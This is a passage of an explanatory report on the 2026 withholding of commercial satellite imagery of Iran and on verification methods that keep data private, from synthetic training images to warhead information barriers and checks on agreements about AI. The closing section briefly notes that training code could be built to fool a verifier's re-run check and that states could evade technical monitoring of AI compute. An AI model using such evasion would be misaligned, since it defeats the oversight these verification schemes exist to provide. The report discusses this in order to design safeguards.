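Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors on 4 June that all its "core customers" still had immediate access to images of the region during the hold, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). He said the purpose was to delay publication that could endanger military operations, and that the media got images as needed where this caused no security problem. The April email, as quoted by The Wire (2026), likewise described a longer "publication delay".

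The hold therefore placed an access limit on any newspaper or university that could not get an image, and a use limit on any customer that had one under contract but could not publish it. The public could not see the image in either case.

Vantor restricted who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating or where enemies were attacking. It described this as its own long-standing policy. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor promised not to delay the images of Iran it gave to journalists through its news programme, although it had never given the media pictures of American or allied forces. But the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Vantor's occasional releases from the Gulf soon stopped.

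Planet wrote in an email that the government had asked every provider to withhold images, while Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. Both statements could be true if Vantor's policy already did what the government wanted. Vantor's customers had less access whether or not the government had contacted the company.

### A request instead of an order

The US government could have ordered the companies to stop. Since 1992, every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licences include a "shutter control" provision, which lets the government make a company withhold images for national security reasons. CJR explains that such an order would be hard to challenge as censorship of the press, because it would go to a satellite company rather than a publisher.

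The government has never formally used shutter control. It narrowed this power in a 2020 revision of the rules, partly because foreign satellites could by then produce much of the same data. It also promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

In 2026 the government asked the companies to withhold images "voluntarily", as Planet wrote in its April email. In March, a Planet spokesperson had said that no government required the 14-day delay and that it was "Planet's decision". According to AFP, licensed companies set up their own restrictions to avoid sanctions, so the government's legal power can influence them even if the government doesn't use it.

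Money gives the government further influence. Planet's defence and intelligence customers paid it $94.2 million in the quarter it reported in June, against $16 million from civil government and $17 million from commercial customers. Their share was

94.2 / (94.2 + 16 + 17) ≈ 74 percent

Some of these customers are foreign, such as the Swedish armed forces, so the American share is smaller. MigNews reports that some satellite companies get up to 59 percent of their revenue from US defence and intelligence agencies. Such a company may legally refuse a request from the US government, but the government is both its largest customer and its regulator.

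A voluntary hold also lacks the safeguards of a formal order. When the government orders a hold, it must limit it to the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. Planet's hold covered whole countries and had no end date, which would be hard to justify under that rule, but the rule didn't apply because the government had not given an order. A newspaper that wanted to go to court would also have had no government decision to challenge.

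The US government had restricted commercial satellite images before. The 1997 defence authorisation act barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign suppliers. For many years the limit was two metres per pixel, and regulators lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In March 2025 the government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the United States had paid for.

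Companies have also imposed delays of their own. During the war in Gaza, Planet held back images for 30 days, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Nathaniel Raymond, who runs a humanitarian research laboratory at Yale, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual", except that the public knew about them. CJR considers the scope and duration of the 2026 limits unprecedented.

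The rule on Israel tied the restriction to what foreign companies sold, so the government eventually had to loosen it as foreign satellites improved. The request behind the 2026 hold had no such condition.

### What analysts could not follow in Iran

Planet's hold covered all of Iran, including the nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan, Fordow and Bushehr and the heavy water plant at Khondab. From 9 March to about 5 July, or 118 days, ordinary customers could not buy new Planet images of any of them. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a New York Times video report that lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the losses. Nobody has published a site-by-site account of what analysts missed, but the satellites' schedules allow a rough estimate.

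At one picture a day, Planet would have taken about 118 pictures of Natanz in that time, some spoiled by cloud. Sentinel-2, the free European alternative, takes a picture about every five days, or roughly 24 in all. Its pixels are 10 metres wide instead of 3, so each picture has about an eleventh as many pixels for the same area.

The effect of this depended on what the analyst was looking for. An access road or a new building stays in place for months and shows up in both sets of pictures. Trucks that gather at a tunnel entrance for two days would almost certainly appear in daily pictures if the sky were clear. With a picture every five days, the chance of seeing them falls to 40 percent. Better software could not find trucks that came and left between Sentinel-2 pictures.

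Analysts also lost a way to confirm what their software detected. Moore and colleagues tested their change detector on Natanz by finding changes in Sentinel-2 images and then checking them against sharper commercial ones. During the hold, an outsider could still have run the detector, but would often have had no recent high-resolution image to help tell a concrete plant from a car park. Ballinger and Toombs describe the same problem with a tool for monitoring destruction in Gaza, which combines European images with sharper American ones. Without the American images, it is harder to identify what kind of building was destroyed and by what weapon.

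The delay was less damaging than the indefinite hold. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a two-week wait mainly reduced his team's certainty in the first days after an event. Those days are crucial for a journalist checking a claim about last night's air strike, but an analyst following the construction of a tunnel over a year can usually wait two weeks.

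Planet's satellites kept taking pictures, so most of its missing images still existed and could be released later. SatNews reports that analysts found extensive damage at Isfahan and Bushehr in the pictures released in July, as well as rapid work to fortify underground military sites. By contrast, there is no footage to release from the months when Iran's centrifuge workshops had no cameras. Vantor's restrictions may also have left permanent gaps. Its satellites mostly photograph what customers order, so when it restricts who may place an order, some pictures are never taken.

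By late November outside analysts were again publishing detailed work on Iranian construction. Anadolu's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security had traced the history of an underground site inside a mountain, 62 kilometres from both the Isfahan nuclear complex and a fortified mountain near Natanz. The images, from Vantor and Sentinel-2, do not show what the site is for, but the institute used them to date one step in the work to between 7 and 12 December 2025. That five-day gap is consistent with Sentinel-2's schedule.

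### European, Asian and Iranian substitutes

Outsiders who needed sharp pictures during the hold went mainly to foreign companies. CJR lists resellers in Australia and Germany, the South Korean company SI Imaging Services, and Airbus in France, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. At an assumed price of $300, one picture a week of five Iranian nuclear sites over 17 weeks would cost

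5 × 17 × 300 = $25,500

Daily pictures from Airbus would cost about $177,000, if the company had the capacity to take them and agreed to sell them. A Planet subscription also gave analysts pictures of places they had not thought to order, which helps when nobody knows where the next site will be.

Data from Europe's Sentinel satellites remained free and open. Bellingcat used radar data from Sentinel-1 to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf. A collapsed building reflects radar differently from an intact one, so software can detect probable damage by comparing the echoes from before and after a strike. The method works best on large buildings that have lost their shape. It would be much less useful for detecting a strike that went through the roof of a centrifuge hall and left the walls standing.

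An unexpected substitute came from Iran, which published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on facilities used by American and allied forces. Because the images came from one side of the war, Washington Post reporters checked them against the last available high-resolution Planet images and newer, coarser ones from Europe's Copernicus Sentinel satellites. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. In all, the reporters identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

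Analysts could use this method for nuclear sites too. An image at 10-metre resolution can confirm that a large building has gone, but it would not reveal that a forger had added or removed a truck. Iran also has little reason to publish sharp pictures of its own enrichment plants.

Militarnyi quoted Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that Chinese companies offered images of the same places soon after American companies stopped. The Chinese companies were a riskier option for American analysts. In May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision, which had published pictures of American military activity, and two other Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. Such sanctions generally make it illegal for Americans to buy from a company.

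### The IAEA's supply

The IAEA still had recent commercial images of Iran at the end of March. On 27 March Iran reported an attack on the heavy water production plant at Khondab. By 29 March the agency had seen severe damage there in commercial satellite images, according to the IAEA report of 4 June. An ordinary Planet customer would have had to wait until about 10 April for a picture taken on the day of the attack, but the indefinite hold began on 4 April and probably extended the wait until July.

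The agency's report does not name the supplier of the picture, so the agency may have counted as one of Planet's core customers or may have got the picture from another company. A single observation in March also does not establish how many images the agency received in May or June. But the agency attributes its lack of knowledge about Iran's uranium and enrichment to a lack of information and access from Iran, which more frequent satellite pictures would not have changed.

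The inspectors seem to have kept at least part of their supply of satellite images, while the people who might check their published findings lost much of theirs. For several months, an independent analyst who doubted the agency's account of Khondab could have looked for large-scale damage in Sentinel images, but would have needed a foreign supplier to see more detail.

### Did the hold protect anyone?

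An Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations centre in Kuwait in the first days of the war. Pictures in The Space Review show that Iranian attacks also destroyed satellite communication terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Officials and members of Congress worried that Iran was using commercial images to choose its targets. A company whose image made an attack possible would have borne serious responsibility for it, even if it had sold the image to Iran through a middleman.

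There is little evidence that Iran did this with American images, and CJR had found none as of May. Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite acquired in 2024, according to a Financial Times investigation. On 27 March an Iranian attack on a Saudi air base reportedly damaged an American radar plane. Planet's 14-day delay had been in force for more than two weeks by then, so Iran either had fresher images from another source or did not need them.

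Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts that companies should keep their images from helping an enemy aim. But he told CJR that a two-week delay solves that problem, and that he was not sure an indefinite hold does. His argument is strong for ships, aircraft and troops, which will probably have moved within two weeks. Neither a delay nor an indefinite hold on new images hides a fixed site, such as a radar station or a barracks, when older images are already in circulation.

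A longer hold has one clearer military benefit, which is to keep Iran from seeing what its missiles hit. Damage remains visible for months, and an army that knows which strikes missed can aim again. This would justify withholding pictures of American bases beyond two weeks. However, Iran's own published images suggest it already had much of this information.

The reason for including Iran's nuclear sites in the hold is less clear. Iran can inspect the damage at Natanz from the ground. New images might have exposed any American or Israeli forces operating nearby, and they might have shown Iran how well its new roofs and buried entrances worked. A short delay would have dealt with the first risk, and any open monitoring carries the second. Exempting the nuclear sites after 14 days would have kept most of the military benefit and restored much of what outside analysts lost.

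Lair suspected that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Commercial images had helped journalists show that an American missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and that bases had suffered more damage than the administration admitted. The timing fits this motive, but it also fits the military explanation, because the embarrassing images and the attacks on bases came in the same week.

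Critics also argue that the hold achieved little because foreign rivals sold the same views. But those images were a better substitute for a government at war than for independent researchers. A government can pay for pictures of a few dozen bases and get help from friendly states. Researchers need cheap, frequent pictures of many places, from a supplier whose images other people will trust, and few companies besides Planet offered that.

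The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give the authorities more leverage over what the companies release. It could also improve on the 2026 arrangements if it replaced private requests with written orders that state an area, a reason and an end date.

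Tighter control would cover a shrinking share of the market, because governments and companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East are adding satellites. The National (2026) expects this to make images harder for any one country to control. Some competitors have already cited the hold as a reason not to buy from Planet. Bill Greer, a former Vantor project manager, is trying to raise money for a non-profit satellite, based outside American jurisdiction, that would serve journalists and aid groups. Until a satellite like this is in orbit, outsiders who want free images of Natanz will depend mainly on the European Union's willingness to keep publishing them.

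## Training and checking without releasing the data

Better software doesn't change a government's or company's reasons for keeping its data closed. Developers can sometimes work without receiving the data, by training a model on substitutes or by sending the model to the owner's computers. For a few questions, inspectors can also use an instrument that shows the answer but hides the underlying measurements.

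### A million pictures of uranium cylinders

Open seismic recordings can replace much of the CTBTO's archive, but there are few open pictures from inside nuclear plants, and the IAEA has to keep its own confidential. The American laboratory Sandia therefore created Limbo, a dataset of a million computer-generated images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, along with hundreds of real photographs for testing. Sandia released it in 2022, according to its poster *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers*, and anyone with a free account can download it.

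Gastelum, Shead and Marshall chose these cylinders for *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* (2023) because they are unclassified, easy to recognise and common at several kinds of plant, so the researchers could find enough real photographs for a test. The 30-inch type carries uranium enriched up to 5 percent, and the 48-inch types hold natural uranium or the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Many things that inspectors would like a model to recognise are much rarer. For example, only three plants in the world reprocess fuel from light-water reactors, according to *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (2025).

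To make the images, the researchers built 3D models of the cylinders from published technical standards, with paint in various states of wear. For each image, a program randomly chose the number of cylinders, their arrangement, and the camera position. The backgrounds were panoramic photographs, mostly of industrial places, which also supplied realistic lighting. Some cylinders were the wrong size for their surroundings or seemed to float, so later images used a 3D model of an oil refinery. Because the program had placed every cylinder, it could record each one's exact outline and type, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand.

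### How the models did on real photographs

Gastelum and colleagues took networks already trained on other images and trained them further on Limbo. One was ResNet-50, which classifies images by whether they contain a certain kind of object. After training on 5,000 synthetic images of 48-inch cylinders, it had a precision above 87 percent and a recall above 85 percent on other synthetic images.

The model did much worse on real photographs. Ten copies trained to distinguish 30-inch cylinders from empty backgrounds averaged about 28 percent precision and about 50 percent recall. The researchers then trained ten more with similar-looking objects, such as propane tanks and beer kegs, as the negative examples. Precision rose to about 58 percent, but recall fell to about 35 percent. Neither version was accurate enough for an inspector to rely on. In a set containing 100 photographs of cylinders,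 the first would find 50 and raise about 130 false alarms, while the second would find 35 and raise about 25.

The fall in recall does not prove that the new examples made the network worse at recognising cylinders, because both versions used a threshold of 0.5 and a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed cylinders. The gap between synthetic and real scores is also hard to measure exactly, because the published figures are for different cylinders and the 48-inch types seem easier to recognise.

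Object detectors had about the same precision on the real photographs but much higher recall. They did even better when the training images included rows of cylinders as well as single ones. Gastelum and colleagues scored the detectors' bounding boxes leniently, reasoning that a badly placed box would still draw an analyst's attention to the right picture.

### What the networks learned instead

The researchers used software that highlights the pixels that most influence a network's answer. The early classifiers responded to cylindrical shapes in general, so they mistook many kinds of real cylinders for uranium containers. The detectors often labelled people as containers because the synthetic images had no people in them. When an image showed a row of cylinders, the classifiers relied almost entirely on the first one or two. In response, the researchers added rows of cylinders, distracting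 objects and computer-generated people to Limbo, but nobody can include every object that might turn up in a plant.

*But it Looks so Real!* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with synthetic pictures of the mechanical arms that handle radioactive material. The researchers kept the arms the same but replaced the panoramic backgrounds with ordinary photographs of industrial places. Accuracy on real photographs fell, and it fell further when the backgrounds were plain colours. Yet the researchers had chosen each background at random, so it contained no clue to whether an arm was present. One possible explanation is that the light on the arms no longer matched the scene behind them, and the network learned to rely on this mismatch, which real photographs do not have.

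Gastelum and colleagues argue that Limbo reveals a limitation of the models. They reason that the images must contain the necessary information, because people easily recognise the cylinders in both real and synthetic images and sometimes cannot tell the two apart. They acknowledge the opposing view that synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, so the underlying problem is a shortage of real labelled images.

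Later work supports both views to some extent. *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (Shead, 2024) presented ways to bring synthetic and real images closer together, and the 2025 article of the same name gives the results. The researchers kept the synthetic images that a network represented in much the same way as real ones, added noise like that of a camera sensor, and dropped images in which the cylinder was too small. A network trained on the remaining images was better at finding 48-inch cylinders in real photographs. This improvement came from changing the training images, so the model was not the whole problem. However, the method needs real photographs for comparison, so it will help least with the rarest objects.

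The networks in these experiments are also old designs. A current model trained on both pictures and text might do much better. Outsiders can test this because Limbo's real photographs are public, though the model's training data may include them.

Synthetic images remove the access limit on training and ease the label limit, because they are generated with their labels. They can show a diversion, but only by a method the designers have thought of. The final test still requires access to a real plant, so the IAEA's 2025 workshop advised the agency to try synthetic data while checking how well such data work in practice. Berkeley Lab's *Researchers demonstrate robotic inspection for nuclear safeguards* (2024) describes such a check, in which researchers went to the Nevada National Security Site to collect data for validating their container-counting software. Synthetic images do not ease an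 observation limit, because they are not evidence of what happened at a plant.

### A working reactor as a test bed

Developers can also collect data at a real plant if its owner agrees. The US Department of Energy did this at Oak Ridge, where it put sensors around a research reactor and a nearby plant that processes radioactive material. The project, called MINOS, records radiation, heat, sound, ground vibration and electrical signals.

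One team used them to estimate how much power the reactor was producing. Rao, Greulich and colleagues (2020), in *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, started from a simple relation:

power ≈ B × coolant flow × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature)

where B depends on the plant's design. Infrared cameras measured the temperatures of the pipes. Together with acoustic sensors and clamps on the power lines, they also showed how hard the pumps and fans were working, which indicates the flow. The temperature difference alone gave an error of 5.1 percent, and the full combination brought it down to about 3.5 percent.

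Ordinary recordings would have been poor training data because the reactor nearly always runs at full power or not at all, so the operators spent several hours running it at intermediate levels. A cooperative owner can thus fix a shortage of labelled examples by deliberately producing the missing ones. But all the data came from one short test at one reactor, so the error could be much larger at other reactors or in another season. A state would also have to let inspectors install some of the sensors close to its equipment.

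Another MINOS team had too few labels despite the owner's full cooperation. In *Tracking Material Transfers at a Nuclear Facility with Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, Dayman, Hite and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect vehicles carrying irradiated material between the two buildings. The material travels in a cask thick enough to block the gamma rays that would normally identify it. However, neutrons striking the cask produce other gamma rays, which shift the measured energies upward. Six detectors along the roads raised alarms when they registered this shift, and a neural network classified whether the alarms followed a known route.

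The sensors had recorded too few transfers to train the network, so the researchers simulated vehicles driving around a map of the site, with assumed rates of missed and false detections. They ran the trained network on real data from May 2020, about 2,200 periods of 20 minutes each. It raised four alarms. One matched a known transfer, and the researchers had not yet explained the other three. Four alarms a month are easy to check, but one confirmed transfer is far too few to estimate how often the network would miss one.

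### Sending the model to the data

If an owner will not release its recordings, a developer can send the owner the model. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run it on their own machines. The owner runs the model on the recordings, using computers with no outside connection, and compares the output with its own records. It then releases only the results both sides agreed to share, such as the number of casks the model found and missed.

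The IAEA and the CTBTO already do part of this by running software on data they hold. The IAEA runs its camera-review software and an offline chatbot on its own machines, and the CTBTO's IDC runs NET-VISA, which outsiders designed. The IAEA would gain something new from training one model on footage that stays in several different states.

Suppose three plants take part in such distributed training. Each starts with the same model, trains it on its own footage and sends back the changed weights. A coordinator combines them as

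w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where w₁ is the set of weights from the first plant and n₁ is its number of labelled images. The coordinator returns the average to the plants, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. If the plants have 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 images, the third contributes 70 percent of each average, so the model may still do poorly in the other two halls.

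The workshop's published advice to the IAEA does not cover training across sites. A strict reading of the agency's confidentiality rules bars staff from using one state's footage to build a tool for another. Training across sites might satisfy that reading because the footage would never move, but it would not help if states regarded the model's weights as confidential too.

Another option is to process recordings inside the sensor. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (Abgrall, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 radiation detectors with cameras at street intersections in Chicago. Each has small computers that can analyse a recording and then discard it, which protects the privacy of passers-by. The researchers have also designed a mode that saves high-rate camera footage only while the radiation detector is picking up something of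 interest. A plant operator might accept a similar camera more readily than one that stores everything. But if the model analysing the footage missed a diversion, the system would also delete the recording that could have exposed the mistake.

### What the weights can give away

Even if the recordings never leave the building, a model's weights can reveal more than the data it has memorised. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so someone with a photograph of a plant can test whether it was in the training set. In distributed training, the weight changes from a single round may be enough to reconstruct some of the images used in it.

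Test scores alone can also reveal information about the data. If an owner reports how many of 1,000 images a model got right and then repeats the test without one of them, the difference shows whether the model got that image right. A dishonest developer could also write training code that hides images in the model's weights, so the owner has to inspect the code as well as the results.

Encryption can keep the coordinator from reading any single plant's changes, leaving only their sum. Developers can also add random noise during training, and a standard called differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. It requires that, for any possible result R,

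P(R with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(R without the record)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including a record makes any result at most about 11 percent more likely, so the result reveals very little about that record.

Protecting single records would not hide the layout of a reactor hall. One camera may photograph the same room 100,000 times a year, and if any one picture were removed, the others would still show the layout. The noise would have to hide the plant's entire contribution, which is feasible with thousands of participants but would probably ruin the model with only three plants.

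Sending the model to the data lets the model use the data, but its developer still cannot see it. The Limbo team looked at the pictures and discovered that its detectors mistook people for containers. A developer who received only a score would know that something was wrong but not what. Labels also remain scarce, although the owner's staff can add some. Use of the results is still limited if the owner has to approve their publication.

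The developer also has to trust the owner. A plant operator with something to hide could run the model on last year's footage and report no problems.

### Comparing a warhead with a trusted one

This problem is hardest for inspectors when they deal with nuclear warheads. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because neither side could let the other examine its warheads without exposing their design. No state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

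An information barrier is meant to make such an inspection possible. An instrument measures the warhead in detail, but a sealed system hides the measurements and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the system. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host worries that it secretly stores the measurements. Neither can fully check it, because modern chips have millions of parts that are too small to inspect.

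The instrument also needs something to compare the warhead with. In template verification, the two sides first choose an object they accept as genuine, for example a warhead taken from a randomly chosen deployed missile. The inspector then checks whether other objects match this template, sometimes called the golden copy.

A zero-knowledge test would show that two objects match and reveal nothing else. For example, a host might want to prove that two sealed boxes weigh the same without disclosing the weight. Each weighs 30 kilograms, so the host prepares two sealed bags of 70 kilograms. The inspector randomly chooses which bag goes on the scale with which box. If the host is honest, the scale reads 100 both times, and because the inspector knows this total in advance, the readings don't disclose the weight of the boxes. If one box weighed only 25 kilograms, the host could prepare a 75-kilogram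 bag to go with it, but half the time the inspector would pair them wrongly and read 105 and 95. After ten rounds with new bags, the host's chance of avoiding detection would be about one in a thousand.

### The neutron-beam proposal of May 2026

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines a template with two kinds of protection. The method sends neutrons through an object and counts those that come out the other side. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at its own particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival times indicate what the object contains. A full record of arrival times would reveal too much, so a circuit counts neutrons only in short time windows that the two sides have agreed on and blocks the rest of the signal.

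The circuit has no software and about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the full signal. The host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, in front of both the template and the object under test, so the inspector can't work out what the reading would have been for the object alone. The combined measurement still reveals a little, because the object can't absorb more than the object and foil together.

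In the demonstration, a thin plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine object and a plate of depleted uranium for a fake. The researchers divided the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons by the count in a window where neither kind of uranium absorbs strongly. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the depleted one. With the measurement errors included, the difference was

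(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.0081² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

standard errors. Identical plates would differ that much by chance about once in a billion tests. Repeated measurements of the enriched plate agreed with each other, so the test also accepted a genuine object.

However, depleted and highly enriched uranium are opposite extremes. With errors of this size, a fake would have to be about halfway between the two ratios to stand out by three standard errors. Longer measurements would help, but halving the error takes four times as many counts. The neutron source was also unstable, and the main result comes from the two days when it was stable.

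Kowitt and colleagues have not tested the circuit with plutonium or with a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. A real warhead component would be more complicated than a flat plate, and small differences in how inspectors positioned it could make a genuine one fail. The researchers also leave open how the two sides would check the detector, cables and neutron source. The test also depends on a genuine template, because if the host supplied a fake one, matching fakes would pass.

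To guard against rigged equipment, the inspectors could supply n copies of the instrument, from which the host destroys and examines all but two. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at

2 / [n(n − 1)]

or about 2 percent for ten copies. This is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. A single rigged copy would survive 20 percent of the time. The other instrument might expose it if it counted wrongly, but not if it counted correctly and secretly stored the signal.

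When both sides can specify a question in advance, an information barrier removes the access limit because inspectors don't need to see the data. It also eases the use limit, because an inspector can announce that an object matched without disclosing a secret. The method needs only one trusted template, rather than the thousands of labelled examples that a neural network might need. But the host still has to bring the object to the instrument, so hidden warheads remain an observation limit. The method is also little use for training AI, because two counts per object give a model almost nothing to learn from. A camera that reported only how many casks had left a pool would be a closer equivalent for safeguards, but its neural network would run on the kind of chip that inspectors cannot fully check.

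### Data centres under an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed similar methods for agreements on AI itself. Such an agreement might require a company to prove that it tested a model before release. The company would want to protect its weights, code and training data, much as an enrichment plant protects its machines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared work followed the rules and that there was no undeclared work. To check the declared work, the paper suggests using small computer clusters that both sides can guard. A cluster would use the company's confidential records to repeat part of a training run and check that it produced the declared result. Ideally, the verifier would learn only whether the results matched.

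To detect undeclared work at a known site, the verifier could account for chip time much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. In a hypothetical example, a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 300,000 chip-days. The company declares 240,000 for training and 50,000 for serving customers, which leaves 10,000 unexplained. If the verifier estimated the total from electricity use with an error of 5 percent, or 15,000 chip-days, the gap could be due to estimation error alone.

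Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But they expect states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems, including how to detect code designed to fool a check that repeats part of a training run. The chips' security features are a particular difficulty because a state may have to rely on a supplier it does not trust. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

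In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) starts from 24 IAEA tools. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential inventory of its chips, servers and other hardware. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. An inventory would also leave the observation limit in place, since a state would not list a secret data centre.

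She considers a public database the most practical first step. The IAEA already has an internal system that collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and uses AI to rank their relevance. Independent researchers could build a similar system for AI without anyone's permission. It would avoid the access limit by using only public information. Researchers could therefore use it to confirm that a company had announced a safety test, but not that the company had run the test on the model it released.
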